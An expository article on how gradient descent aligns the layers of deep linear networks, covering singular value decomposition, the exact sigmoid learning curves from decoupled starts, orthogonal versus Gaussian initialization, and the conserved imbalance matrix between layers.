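# How gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks

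## Deep linear networks and what layer alignment means

An ordinary neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, applies a nonlinear activation function to each number that comes out, and repeats this layer after layer. A deep linear network leaves out the activation functions. Since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, the whole network can compute only what a single matrix could. But gradient descent, the standard training method, behaves very differently on a stack of matrices than on a single one. Deep linear networks are useful for studying training because this behavior resembles that of ordinary networks and mathematicians can often work it out exactly.

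A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others. Two adjacent layers are aligned when the direction in which the first layer's output is strongest is also the direction that the next layer amplifies most, as happens in many trained deep linear networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the training dynamics for networks that start out aligned. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that gradient descent produces alignment in networks that learn to separate two classes.

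### The network, the loss and the training rule

Write the network as

f(x) = W_L ... W_2 W_1 x.

The network multiplies an input vector x by L weight matrices in turn, starting with W_1. The vectors passed from one matrix to the next are the hidden layers, and their lengths are the widths. The output depends on the weights only through the product P = W_L ... W_1, called the end-to-end matrix. A hidden layer of width p limits the rank of P to at most p. In *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, Cohen and Razin (2024) assume that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, so that the network can represent any linear map.

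Training uses examples, which are pairs of an input x_i and a target y_i, and a loss that measures the network's error on them. The squared loss, ½ Σ ‖y_i − P x_i‖², suits targets that are numbers or vectors. The logistic loss suits two classes, with labels y_i of +1 or −1 and a single output f(x_i); it is the average of ln(1 + e^(−y_i f(x_i))) over the examples. An output of zero gives a loss of 0.69, a correct output of size 2 gives 0.13, and a correct output of size 5 gives 0.007, but the loss never reaches zero. If some linear function classifies every example correctly, the data are called linearly separable, and scaling that function up always lowers the loss. No finite weights are then optimal, the weights grow forever, and the interesting question is which direction they grow in.

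At each step, gradient descent changes each weight matrix W_k to W_k − η ∂loss/∂W_k, where η is a small step size. Most proofs use gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, which follows the differential equation dW_k/dt = −∂loss/∂W_k. Gradient flow never increases the loss, but gradient descent can if a step is too large. Cohen and Razin note two ways to extend results about gradient flow to real training, either by redoing the argument with finite steps or by bounding the distance between the two paths.

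### Why a linear function has nonlinear training

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to P, computed as though one could adjust P directly. For the squared loss, G = Σ (P x_i − y_i) x_i^T. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one layer:

∂loss/∂W_k = (W_L ... W_(k+1))^T G (W_(k−1) ... W_1)^T.

All the layers above W_k appear on the left and all the layers below it on the right. How fast one layer changes therefore depends on every other layer, and G contains the product of all the layers. Saxe and colleagues point out that with the squared loss and two layers, the equations contain terms up to cubic in the weights. With L layers, the degree rises to 2L − 1.

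The effect appears even with one input and one output, where the correct function is multiplication by s = 1. A single weight w follows dw/dt = 1 − w and starts approaching its target immediately. Two weights in sequence follow dw_1/dt = w_2 (1 − w_2 w_1) and dw_2/dt = w_1 (1 − w_2 w_1). If both start at 0.01, their product initially grows at a rate of about 0.0002, some five thousand times slower than the single weight. Growth speeds up as the weights get larger, which produces a long plateau followed by rapid improvement, a pattern also seen when training nonlinear networks.

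The loss is also no longer convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, even if it was convex in P. Cohen and Razin prove this by setting every weight to zero. The gradient is then zero for every layer, since each layer's gradient contains at least one other layer as a factor. If the loss were convex in the weights, this point would have to be a global minimum. But zero weights give P = 0, which is the best linear map only in degenerate problems.

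Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, identified the points where the gradient is zero for a network with n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer of p ≤ n units, trained with squared loss. They assumed that the covariance matrix of the inputs is invertible and that the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions of y from x has n distinct positive eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, every local minimum is global, and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle point, from which the loss decreases in some direction. At the minimum, P is the ordinary least-squares solution followed by a projection onto the p leading eigenvectors of the second covariance matrix. Projecting onto any other p eigenvectors gives a saddle. With n = 4 and p = 2, there are six ways to choose the eigenvectors. One gives the minimum and the other five give saddles.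 Points of lower rank, such as the origin, are also saddles.

Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features carry over to several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that all local minima are global for the squared loss at any depth and any widths, under milder conditions on the data. With two or more hidden layers, however, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature. For example, the one-dimensional loss ½ (s − w_3 w_2 w_1)² has all second derivatives equal to zero at the origin, so the surface there is flatter than at an ordinary saddle and gradient descent can take very long to leave.

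Baldi and Hornik noted in 1989 that the minimum of the loss fixes the product P = W_2 W_1 but leaves the individual layers largely free. For any invertible matrix C, replacing W_1 by C W_1 and W_2 by W_2 C^(−1) leaves P unchanged. They expected that gradient descent would usually end with a C that looked rather random. Because the loss is the same for every C, if training reliably produces layers that fit each other in a special way, the cause must lie in the starting weights and the path that gradient descent takes from them.

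### Singular values and singular vectors

The singular value decomposition precisely defines "the direction a matrix stretches most". Every matrix M factors as M = U S V^T. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns of U, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. S is diagonal, and its entries, the singular values, are non-negative and by convention listed in decreasing order. M maps each right singular vector to the matching left singular vector times the matching singular value.

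The matrix M with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) maps the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to (4, 0)/√2, which is 2.83 times (1, 0). It maps the unit vector (1, −1)/√2 to (0, 2)/√2, which is 1.41 times (0, 1). The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, which makes these the singular pairs of M, with singular values 2.83 and 1.41. M stretches every other unit vector by a factor between these two.

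The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. For M it is √10, about 3.16. The spectral-to-Frobenius ratio is the largest singular value divided by the Frobenius norm, which gives 0.89 for M. The ratio is 1 exactly when the matrix has rank one, meaning it has a single nonzero singular value and all its outputs lie along one line.

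### Layer alignment, with two examples

Let u_k and v_k be the top left and top right singular vectors of layer W_k. The vector u_k is an output direction of W_k and v_(k+1) is an input direction of W_(k+1), so both are vectors in the same hidden layer's space and can be compared. Ji and Telgarsky measure alignment by |v_(k+1) · u_k|, which is 1 when the two vectors lie on the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. The absolute value is needed because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, since flipping u_k and v_k together leaves W_k unchanged.

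Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extend the definition to all the singular vectors. They call a network aligned if one can decompose its layers so that U_k = V_(k+1) for every neighbouring pair, with the singular values in any order and with either sign. In the product W_(k+1) W_k the factor V_(k+1)^T U_k is then the identity and drops out, and the whole network reduces to

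P = U_L (S_L ... S_1) V_1^T.

The matrices in the middle are diagonal, so multiplying the layers only requires multiplying their corresponding diagonal entries. If all the layers have rank one, the two definitions agree.

The end-to-end matrix P = [4 0; 0 0] multiplies the first input coordinate by 4 and discards the second. Here are two ways to build it from two layers.

| | Aligned | Not aligned |
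|---|---|---|
| W_1 | [2 0; 0 0] | [2 0; 2 0] |
| W_2 | [2 0; 0 0] | [2 0; 0 0] |
| W_2 W_1 | [4 0; 0 0] | [4 0; 0 0] |
| Hidden vector for input (x_1, x_2) | (2x_1, 0) | (2x_1, 2x_1) |
| u_1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| v_2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Overlap of u_1 and v_2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Sum of squared weights | 8 | 12 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same loss on any data. Baldi and Hornik's matrix C, here [1 0; 1 1], turns the first into the second. In the unaligned network, the second hidden coordinate is 2x_1, but W_2 multiplies it by zero. The weight in W_1 that produces this coordinate adds 4 to the sum of squared weights without affecting the output. Ji and Telgarsky describe aligned layers as ones that do not "waste norm" in this way.

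Misaligned rank-one layers need larger weights to produce the same product. If W_1 has singular value a and W_2 has singular value b, the product has singular value abc, where c = |v_2 · u_1| is the overlap. For the product to have singular value 4, ab must equal 4/c, and since a² + b² is at least 2ab, the sum of squared weights is at least 8/c. This minimum is 8 with full overlap and 11.3 with an overlap of 0.71. The example in the table has a sum of 12 because its two singular values are also unequal. By a lemma in *Scalable Algorithms for Tractable Schatten Quasi-Norm Minimization* (2016), the smallest possible sum for two factors is twice the sum of the singular values of their product, so no choice of layers gives a sum below 8.

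Alignment alone does not guarantee the minimum. The layers [1 0; 0 0] and [4 0; 0 0] are aligned and produce the same P, but their squared entries sum to 17. The pair W_1 = [2 0; 0 5] and W_2 = [2 0; 0 0] also produces P, and its squared entries sum to 33. It counts as aligned under the definition of Radhakrishnan and colleagues because both matrices are diagonal and share all their singular vectors, even though W_1 puts its largest weight on a coordinate that W_2 removes. Both pairs lack balance, the condition W_k W_k^T = W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1).

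The left singular vectors of W_k are the eigenvectors of W_k W_k^T, and the right singular vectors of W_(k+1) are the eigenvectors of W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1). Balance makes these two matrices equal, so neighbouring layers share these singular vectors and their nonzero singular values. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, prove that for square layers, any depth and a fixed P of full rank, the sum of squared weights is smallest exactly when the layers are balanced. Balanced factorizations of the same P differ only by rotations or reflections of the hidden layers.

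### Three relations that share the name

Papers on training use "alignment" for several relations, all distinct from the alignment of AI systems with human intentions. Layer alignment is a relation between the weight matrices W_k and W_(k+1), and it doesn't involve the data. For example, the output of the aligned network in the table depends only on the first input coordinate, so if the targets depend only on the second, its predictions are useless even though its layers are perfectly aligned.

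Data alignment means that v_1 or u_L, or all the outer singular vectors, coincide with directions that the training data fix. In Ji and Telgarsky's two-class problem with the logistic loss, v_1 approaches the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector that separates the classes with the greatest distance from the boundary to the nearest example. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) measures alignment with the data through the network's tangent kernel K. For two inputs, K is the dot product of the gradients of their outputs with respect to all the weights, so it measures how much a training step on one example moves the output on the other. The alignment measure is y^T K y / (‖K‖_F |y|²), where y is the vector of targets and ‖K‖_F is the Frobenius norm of K on the training examples. It reaches 1 when K is proportional to y y^T, so that the kernel's only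 structure is that of the targets. A network can have data alignment without layer alignment. If the targets depend on the first coordinate alone, v_1 aligns with the data in both columns of the table, including the one whose layers do not match.

Weight–gradient alignment is alignment between the weights and the direction in which training changes them. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, treat all the weights as one vector and show that this vector and the negative gradient converge to the same direction, so late training lengthens the weight vector but hardly turns it. Their result covers homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. It requires the logistic or exponential loss, correct classification of every training example at the start, and a continuous gradient, which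 rules out the ReLU activation. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar name for a relation within a single layer, one of six it proposes between a layer's weights, its activations and their gradients.

In a linear network with one output, exact weight–gradient alignment implies layer alignment. The gradient with respect to W_k is the column vector (W_L ... W_(k+1))^T times the row vector G (W_(k−1) ... W_1)^T, so it has rank one. If every weight matrix is proportional to its gradient, then every weight matrix also has rank one, and u_k lies along the column vector. This column vector is W_(k+1)^T times another vector, so it lies along v_(k+1) because W_(k+1) has rank one. Hence u_k = ±v_(k+1).

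## 2013: exact learning curves from aligned starting weights

Each layer's gradient depends on the weights of every other layer, so the equations for training a deep linear network are hard to solve. Saxe and colleagues found that they can be solved exactly if the layers start out aligned with each other and with the training data. Training then splits into independent problems, one for each singular direction of the data. The solutions explain the long plateaus in learning and predict which patterns in the data a network learns first. But they assume alignment from the start, and don't explain how a network with random weights would become aligned.

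### From weight matrices to modes

Consider two layers trained with the squared loss. Training depends on the data only through two matrices, the input correlation matrix C_xx = Σ x_i x_i^T and the input-output correlation matrix C_yx = Σ y_i x_i^T. Gradient flow follows

τ dW_1/dt = W_2^T (C_yx − W_2 W_1 C_xx)

τ dW_2/dt = (C_yx − W_2 W_1 C_xx) W_1^T.

The constant τ is one divided by the step size, so t counts gradient descent steps. The expression in brackets is the part of the input-output correlation that the network doesn't yet reproduce.

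Saxe and colleagues first assume whitened inputs, meaning C_xx is the identity matrix. Whitening is a common preprocessing step that rotates and rescales the inputs so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The best linear map is then C_yx, which contains everything about the data that affects training.

Its singular value decomposition, C_yx = U S V^T, divides the data into modes. Mode m links an input direction (column m of V) to an output direction (column m of U), and its strength s_m measures how strongly the two vary together. For example, if the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, one mode might link the difference between animals and plants to properties such as moving and having roots.

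The next step is to describe the weights in terms of these directions. Let M_1 = W_1 V and M_2 = U^T W_2. Multiplying the first equation by V on the right and the second by U^T on the left gives

τ dM_1/dt = M_2^T (S − M_2 M_1)

τ dM_2/dt = (S − M_2 M_1) M_1^T.

Now the target S is diagonal. Let a_m be column m of M_1, the hidden vector that the first layer produces from the input direction of mode m. Let b_m be row m of M_2, the hidden direction that the second layer converts into the output direction of mode m. The dot product a_m · b_m is the strength with which the network currently represents mode m. When m ≠ n, a_m · b_n is an unwanted connection from the input direction of mode m to the output direction of mode n.

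Written out for each mode, the equations are

τ da_m/dt = (s_m − a_m · b_m) b_m − Σ_(n≠m) (a_m · b_n) b_n

τ db_m/dt = (s_m − a_m · b_m) a_m − Σ_(n≠m) (b_m · a_n) a_n.

The first term in each equation is cooperative. While the network underestimates mode m, a_m moves in the direction of b_m and b_m moves in the direction of a_m. With this term alone, the sum a_m + b_m would grow at the same relative rate as the difference a_m − b_m shrinks, so the two vectors would become nearly parallel. The remaining terms are competitive and push a_m away from the b vectors of all other modes until the unwanted connections vanish. Two modes that start out using the same hidden direction therefore interfere with each other, which makes the equations hard to solve from arbitrary starting weights.

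Removing the unwanted connections is not enough to align the layers. The unaligned network in the earlier table has no unwanted connections, and its a_1 · b_1 has the correct value of 4, but a_1 = (2, 2) and b_1 = (2, 0) point 45 degrees apart.

### Starting weights that remove the competition

Saxe and colleagues avoid the interference by choosing special starting weights. They assign each mode its own direction r_m in the hidden layer, with all these directions perpendicular to each other, and set a_m = a r_m and b_m = b r_m. The numbers a and b can differ from mode to mode. In matrix form,

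W_1 = R D_1 V^T and W_2 = U D_2 R^T,

where the columns of R are the directions r_m, and D_1 and D_2 are diagonal. The left singular vectors of W_1 are the columns of R, and so are the right singular vectors of W_2, which gives layer alignment. The outer singular vectors are those of C_yx, which gives data alignment. If the hidden layer has too few units to give every mode a direction, the strongest modes get one each and the others start with zero weights.

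With this decoupled start, every competitive term is zero because the dot products between different modes are zero. The cooperative term changes a_m and b_m only along r_m, so they stay on that line and the competitive terms stay zero forever. Alignment therefore persists exactly, and each mode reduces to two numbers:

τ da/dt = b (s − ab)

τ db/dt = a (s − ab).

The decoupled start is useful for analysis but not for practical training. Building it requires the singular value decomposition of C_yx, and when the inputs are whitened, that decomposition already gives the best linear map.

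The two-number system has a conserved quantity. The rate of change of a² is 2ab(s − ab)/τ, and the rate of change of b² is the same, so a² − b² never changes. Saxe and colleagues derive this from a symmetry, using Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities: multiplying a by any number and dividing b by it leaves the error unchanged. (Results from 2018 extend the conservation law to whole weight matrices, whether or not they are aligned.)

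Because of this law, a and b move along a hyperbola until their product reaches s. For s = 2, weights that start at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 end at about 1.43 and 1.40, while weights that start at a = 3 and b = 0.1 end at about 3.07 and 0.65. Small starting weights lead to nearly equal layers because a² − b² stays small while a and b grow. The point a = b = 0 is also stationary, but it is unstable, and training approaches it only if a = −b exactly.

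### The sigmoid learning curve

To get a simple formula, Saxe and colleagues set a = b, which is a reasonable approximation for small random weights. Let u = ab be the strength with which the network represents the mode (a single number, not to be confused with the singular vectors u_k). Then

τ du/dt = 2u (s − u).

Separating the variables gives the time that u takes to rise from u0 to a later value u_f:

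t = (τ/2s) ln[ u_f (s − u0) / (u0 (s − u_f)) ].

Solving for u_f gives the entire learning curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0).

The curve is a sigmoid. It stays near zero, rises quickly, and levels off at s.

With τ = 1, u0 = 0.001, and two modes of strengths 2 and 0.5, the strong mode is half learned (u = 1) at t = ¼ ln(1999) ≈ 1.90, and the weak mode is half learned (u = 0.25) at t = ln(499) ≈ 6.21. If a single weight matrix is trained on the same data, its modes follow τ du/dt = s − u, so both are half learned at t ≈ 0.69. The table gives the percentage of each mode learned over time.

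| Time t | Two layers, s = 2 | Two layers, s = 0.5 | Single matrix, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 1% | 86% |
| 4 | 100% | 10% | 98% |
| 6 | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The network learns the stronger mode first because the learned strength u is a factor in its own growth rate. While u is small, τ du/dt is about 2su, so u grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, and quadrupling s quadruples that rate. In a single matrix, a stronger mode also grows faster, but it has proportionally further to go, so both modes reach any given percentage of their final strength at almost the same time.

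Smaller starting weights separate the modes further. With u0 = 0.000001, the half-learning times in the example become 3.63 and 13.12, and the gap between them widens from 4.3 to 9.5. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength always takes (τ/2s) ln(81), which is about 1.1 for the strong mode. As u0 shrinks, only the plateau gets longer, so learning looks more and more like a sudden jump.

In an appendix, Saxe and colleagues also solve the case of unequal a and b and find that the learning time remains roughly proportional to 1/s if both start small. Random starting weights make a and b nearly equal, since a_m and b_m are then random vectors with many entries and have similar lengths.

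### Deeper networks

The same method works for any number of layers. The starting weights must satisfy W_k = R_(k+1) D_k R_k^T, where each R_k is an orthogonal matrix (one with perpendicular unit columns), each D_k is diagonal, R_1 = V and R_(L+1) = U. This aligns all neighboring layers. The hidden layers can have different widths. Each mode reduces to L numbers, one per weight matrix, whose target product is s. If the numbers start equal, they stay equal.

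Saxe and colleagues count the layers of neurons, including the input and output, so a network with N layers of neurons has L = N − 1 weight matrices. The strength u of each mode follows

τ du/dt = (N − 1) u^(2 − 2/(N−1)) (s − u).

With N = 2, this is the equation for a single weight matrix, and with N = 3 it is the sigmoid equation. In deeper networks the power of u is greater than one, so growth from a small start is slower than exponential at first and then accelerates sharply. With three weight matrices and the same u0 = 0.001, the modes of strength 2 and 0.5 are half learned at t ≈ 4.66 and t ≈ 17.84. The stronger mode is still learned first, but the gap between these times is about three times as long as with two matrices.

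With τ fixed, the equation implies that learning time shrinks to zero as N goes to infinity, because the factor N − 1 grows without limit. Gradient descent cannot achieve this speedup in practice, because it takes finite steps and the loss surface near the minimum curves more sharply with depth. Saxe and colleagues estimate that the largest stable step size falls in proportion to 1/(N s²). After correcting for this, they find that an infinitely deep network takes only a finite number of steps more than one with three layers of neurons. The delay is about cs/u0, where c is a constant that depends on how aggressively one sets the step size.

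A finite delay can still be very large. Suppose s = 2 and training runs until u is within 0.001 of s. With u0 = 0.001, their formulas give about 15c steps for three layers of neurons and about 2,000c for infinitely many. With u0 = 0.5, they give 8.7c and 11.7c. Depth therefore adds few steps only if the product of all the layers starts with substantial strength in every mode, which Saxe and colleagues identify as the key to training deep networks quickly. These step counts also leave out the extra computation that each step takes in a deeper network.

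Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 50,000 training images of 784 pixels and ten output classes. The networks had 15 different depths, from 3 to 100 layers of neurons, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. All began from decoupled weights with u0 = 0.001. For each depth, they tried 20 step sizes and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold in the fewest steps. The number of steps leveled off as depth increased, and the best step size fell in proportion to 1/N, as the theory predicts. The final error was far worse than nonlinear networks achieve.

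### Random starts and nonlinear networks

Everything so far assumes that the network begins aligned. Ordinary training begins from random weights, where the competitive terms aren't zero. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations but did not prove that such networks become aligned.

Their training set had 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with a vector of 1,000 features. They generated the features from a binary tree with five levels. Each feature had a 0.1 probability of flipping along each branch, so patterns on nearby branches shared more features. They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and a second network with the nonlinear activation function tanh, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squashes large ones to between −1 and 1. A nonlinear network has no end-to-end matrix, so they computed the correlation between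 its inputs and outputs during training and measured how much of each mode the correlation contained.

Both networks learned the modes one after another along roughly sigmoid curves, and the formula approximated both reasonably well. Saxe and colleagues measured how far the half-learning times departed from the predicted ones over 100 random starts. They attribute the delays to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, also to the nonlinearity.

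The match for the linear network suggests that small random weights become nearly decoupled early in training. The evidence is indirect because the curves show the strength of each mode in the whole network, not each layer's singular vectors. In 2021, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan explained how this alignment can occur before the loss falls. The match for the tanh network is weaker evidence about nonlinear training, because small weights keep tanh close to linear early on. Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions to lose accuracy once a network enters its nonlinear regime. They also warn that the tanh match probably depends on the problem.

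According to *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, most real-world scenarios violate the assumption of a decoupled start. Researchers still rely on it to keep the analysis tractable. For example, in *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) list alignment with the data among their assumptions when they extend the mode equations to networks with ReLU activations.

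The formula also leaves out noise. It describes gradient descent on all the data at once, but most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for each mode that includes this noise, again assuming balanced and aligned weights. The equation has the same driving term as the 2013 depth equation, plus terms that depend on the step size and batch size. The noise in a mode peaks before the network has finished learning it. When the targets themselves contain no noise, the predicted peak is at 50% of the mode's final strength with two weight matrices and at 60% with four.

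In Corlouer and colleagues' simulations, networks with six weight matrices learned five modes in order of strength with and without batch noise, but the noise slowed learning. The qualitative predictions also held in networks not fully balanced or aligned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite work in which stronger batch noise, small starting weights, greater depth and an explicit penalty on large weights all reinforce the tendency to learn some components of a task before others. Corlouer and colleagues find a more limited effect in their setting, where noise changes how long the modes take to learn but not their order.

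### Pretraining, orthogonal weights and Gaussian weights

In 2013, many researchers pretrained each layer of a deep network to reconstruct its own input, without labels, before training the whole network on the actual task. Pretraining often sped up the later training. Saxe and colleagues showed that, in a linear network, pretraining can produce the decoupled starting weights without anyone computing the singular value decomposition of the task.

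When the targets equal the inputs, the input-output correlation matrix is just C_xx = Q Λ Q^T. The columns of Q are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of variances. Pretraining from small random weights therefore brings the first layer close to W_1 = R M^(1/2) Q^T, where R is orthogonal and M is a diagonal matrix that approaches the identity. A decoupled start for the actual task would need V in place of Q. So pretraining gives a decoupled start if

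Q = V,

meaning that the principal components of the inputs are also the input directions of the task's modes. The strength of each mode then starts near one, which removes most of the plateau.

Whether this condition holds depends on the task. Suppose two uncorrelated input coordinates have variances 4 and 1. If the target is the first coordinate, the task's input direction is (1, 0), which is a principal component. If the target is the sum of the coordinates, C_yx is proportional to (4, 1), which is not a principal component, so pretraining does not decouple the modes.

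The condition approximately holds for a dataset if V^T C_xx V is close to diagonal, and Saxe and colleagues found that it is for MNIST. They trained linear networks with a depth of five and 200 units per hidden layer. The pretrained network learned faster than one with small random weights, even counting the time spent on pretraining. This was partly because the random weights were so small, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and networks that start with small weights go through long plateaus in learning.

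A fairer comparison uses larger random weights. A standard choice was to draw each weight from a distribution with mean zero and variance one divided by the width, so that a layer preserves a vector's length on average. On MNIST, networks that started this way still needed more training steps as depth increased, while pretrained networks did not. Networks that started with random orthogonal matrices had a learning-time curve indistinguishable from that of pretrained networks.

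The difference appears when the layers are multiplied. A product of square orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1 at any depth. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values for products of 1,000 by 1,000 random Gaussian matrices and found that, as depth grew, most of them became tiny while a few became very large. Such a product preserves the length of a typical vector only by amplifying a few directions and almost erasing the rest. Gradients passing back through the layers are distorted in the same way. They used the term dynamical isometry for the desirable case in which all the singular values stay near a common value. This property can also persist in nonlinear networks. In simulated tanh networks with 100 layers of 1,000 units, orthogonal weights at a suitable scale kept a substantial fraction of the singular values at moderate size.

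A square orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, so any perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors. Orthogonal starting weights therefore align neighboring layers with each other, but they are not a decoupled start because nothing aligns the layers with the data. Their advantage comes from the equal singular values of their product, and learning from them need not follow the sigmoid formula.

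Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) later proved this advantage in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*. With orthogonal starting weights, gradient descent converges quickly to a global minimum if the hidden layers are wide enough. The required width depends on the number of outputs and on how unevenly the inputs vary, but not on depth. With the best step size, the error shrinks at about the same rate per step as in ordinary linear regression. With Gaussian weights, if the widths grow no faster than the depth raised to some fixed power less than 1, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays almost constant for a number of steps that is exponential in a power of the depth.

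The proof for orthogonal weights works by showing that the singular values of each partial product of layers stay within about 10% of their starting values throughout training. The network fits the data through small changes to every layer. In the sigmoid solution, the weights instead start near zero and grow by large factors.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli later used the solution to model how children acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, and sometimes go through long periods of little change followed by rapid reorganization. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the three researchers trained two-layer linear networks to predict the properties of items.

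The paper's smallest dataset has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The singular value decomposition gives a mode shared by all items, one that separates animals from plants, one that separates the canary from the salmon, and one that separates the oak from the rose. The strengths of these modes are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. The network therefore learns what the items have in common first, then the difference between animals and plants, and finally the differences within each group. More generally, when properties pass down a branching tree with occasional mutations, broader branches correspond to stronger modes, so a two-layer network learns the tree from the top down.

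This ordering can produce temporary wrong predictions. If true properties are scored 1 and false ones 0, the correct output for whether a salmon can fly is 0. The mode shared by all items contributes 0.25 to this output, since one item in four can fly. The animal-plant mode adds another 0.25, since one animal in two can fly. The canary-salmon mode contributes −0.5, which brings the total to zero. This mode is weaker, so the network learns it later, and in the meantime the output rises toward 0.5 before falling. A single matrix learns all the modes at the same relative rate, so its output never rises and falls like this.

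Saxe and colleagues state that their solution assumes small learning steps, layers that start with roughly equal strength in each mode, and modes that start approximately decoupled. The last two conditions hold approximately for small random weights. Saxe and colleagues report that connections between different modes decay during training, and they support the approximation with simulations. A network that starts with large weights or already contains substantial knowledge can learn very differently.

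The size of the starting weights also affects the hidden layer. When they are small, the learned weights are approximately W_1 = R A^(1/2) V^T and W_2 = U A^(1/2) R^T, where A is the diagonal matrix of learned strengths and R is an arbitrary rotation or reflection. R depends on the random starting weights, so individual hidden units in different networks respond differently to the same item. But R does not change the dot products between hidden vectors, so items with similar hidden vectors in one network also have similar hidden vectors in another. In simulations, pairs of networks that started with small random weights had nearly identical patterns of similarity between items, whereas pairs that started with large random weights did not, even though the networks in each pair learned the same input-output map.

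Saxe and colleagues point out that, as a model of human cognition, the network cannot capture phenomena that need nonlinear processing, such as computations that depend on context. Some nonlinear language models also learn in order from broad to fine. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer trained for 150,000 steps on an artificial grammar learned global categories very early, intermediate ones by step 69,000 and the most local ones only by step 134,000. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), language models acquire broader categories of meaning sooner, and the singular value of each concept indicates its importance. These results fit the linear theory's ordering, but the order alone can't establish that the same mechanism produces it, since a transformer's layers do not reduce to independent modes.

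## 2018: the quantity that gradient flow conserves between layers

With a decoupled start, the two layers carry each mode with strengths a and b, and a² − b² never changes. This is a special case of a wider law. For any starting weights, any data and any differentiable loss, gradient flow conserves a whole matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, the imbalance matrix

Δ_k = W_k W_k^T − W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1).

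Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used the law to derive an equation for the motion of the end-to-end matrix. Their proof assumed that the entire network was linear. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that the law holds for any two neighbouring layers with no activation function between them.

### The proof

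Hold all the other layers fixed. The loss then depends on W_k and W_(k+1) only through the product W_(k+1) W_k. Let M be the gradient of the loss with respect to that product. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂W_(k+1) = M W_k^T and ∂loss/∂W_k = W_(k+1)^T M.

Multiplying the first equation on the left by W_(k+1)^T, and the second on the right by W_k^T, gives the same matrix both times:

W_(k+1)^T ∂loss/∂W_(k+1) = W_(k+1)^T M W_k^T = (∂loss/∂W_k) W_k^T.

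Call this matrix B. Since gradient flow sets dW/dt = −∂loss/∂W, the product rule gives

d/dt (W_k W_k^T) = −(B + B^T) and d/dt (W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1)) = −(B + B^T).

The two rates are equal, so Δ_k stays constant.

Each diagonal entry of Δ_k belongs to one hidden unit. It is the sum of the squares of the unit's incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. Adding up the diagonal gives the trace, ‖W_k‖_F² − ‖W_(k+1)‖_F², so the squared Frobenius norms of two neighbouring layers always grow or shrink by the same amount. (With ReLU activations the diagonal entries remain constant, but the rest of the matrix need not.)

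### Where the law comes from

The source of the law is the freedom that Baldi and Hornik noticed in 1989: replacing W_1 by C W_1 and W_2 by W_2 C^(−1) leaves the network's output unchanged. Take C = I + εA with a tiny ε. The weights then shift in the direction (A W_1, −W_2 A). The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to it, and under gradient flow

⟨dW_1/dt, A W_1⟩ − ⟨dW_2/dt, W_2 A⟩ = 0,

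where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, derive the conservation law from this equation. If A is symmetric, the left side is half the rate of change of the trace of A Δ_1, and since this holds for every symmetric A, all of Δ_1 is constant. If A is antisymmetric (A^T = −A), then C is a small rotation of the hidden layer. The trace of A Δ_1 is then zero for any weights at all, so rotations yield no law.

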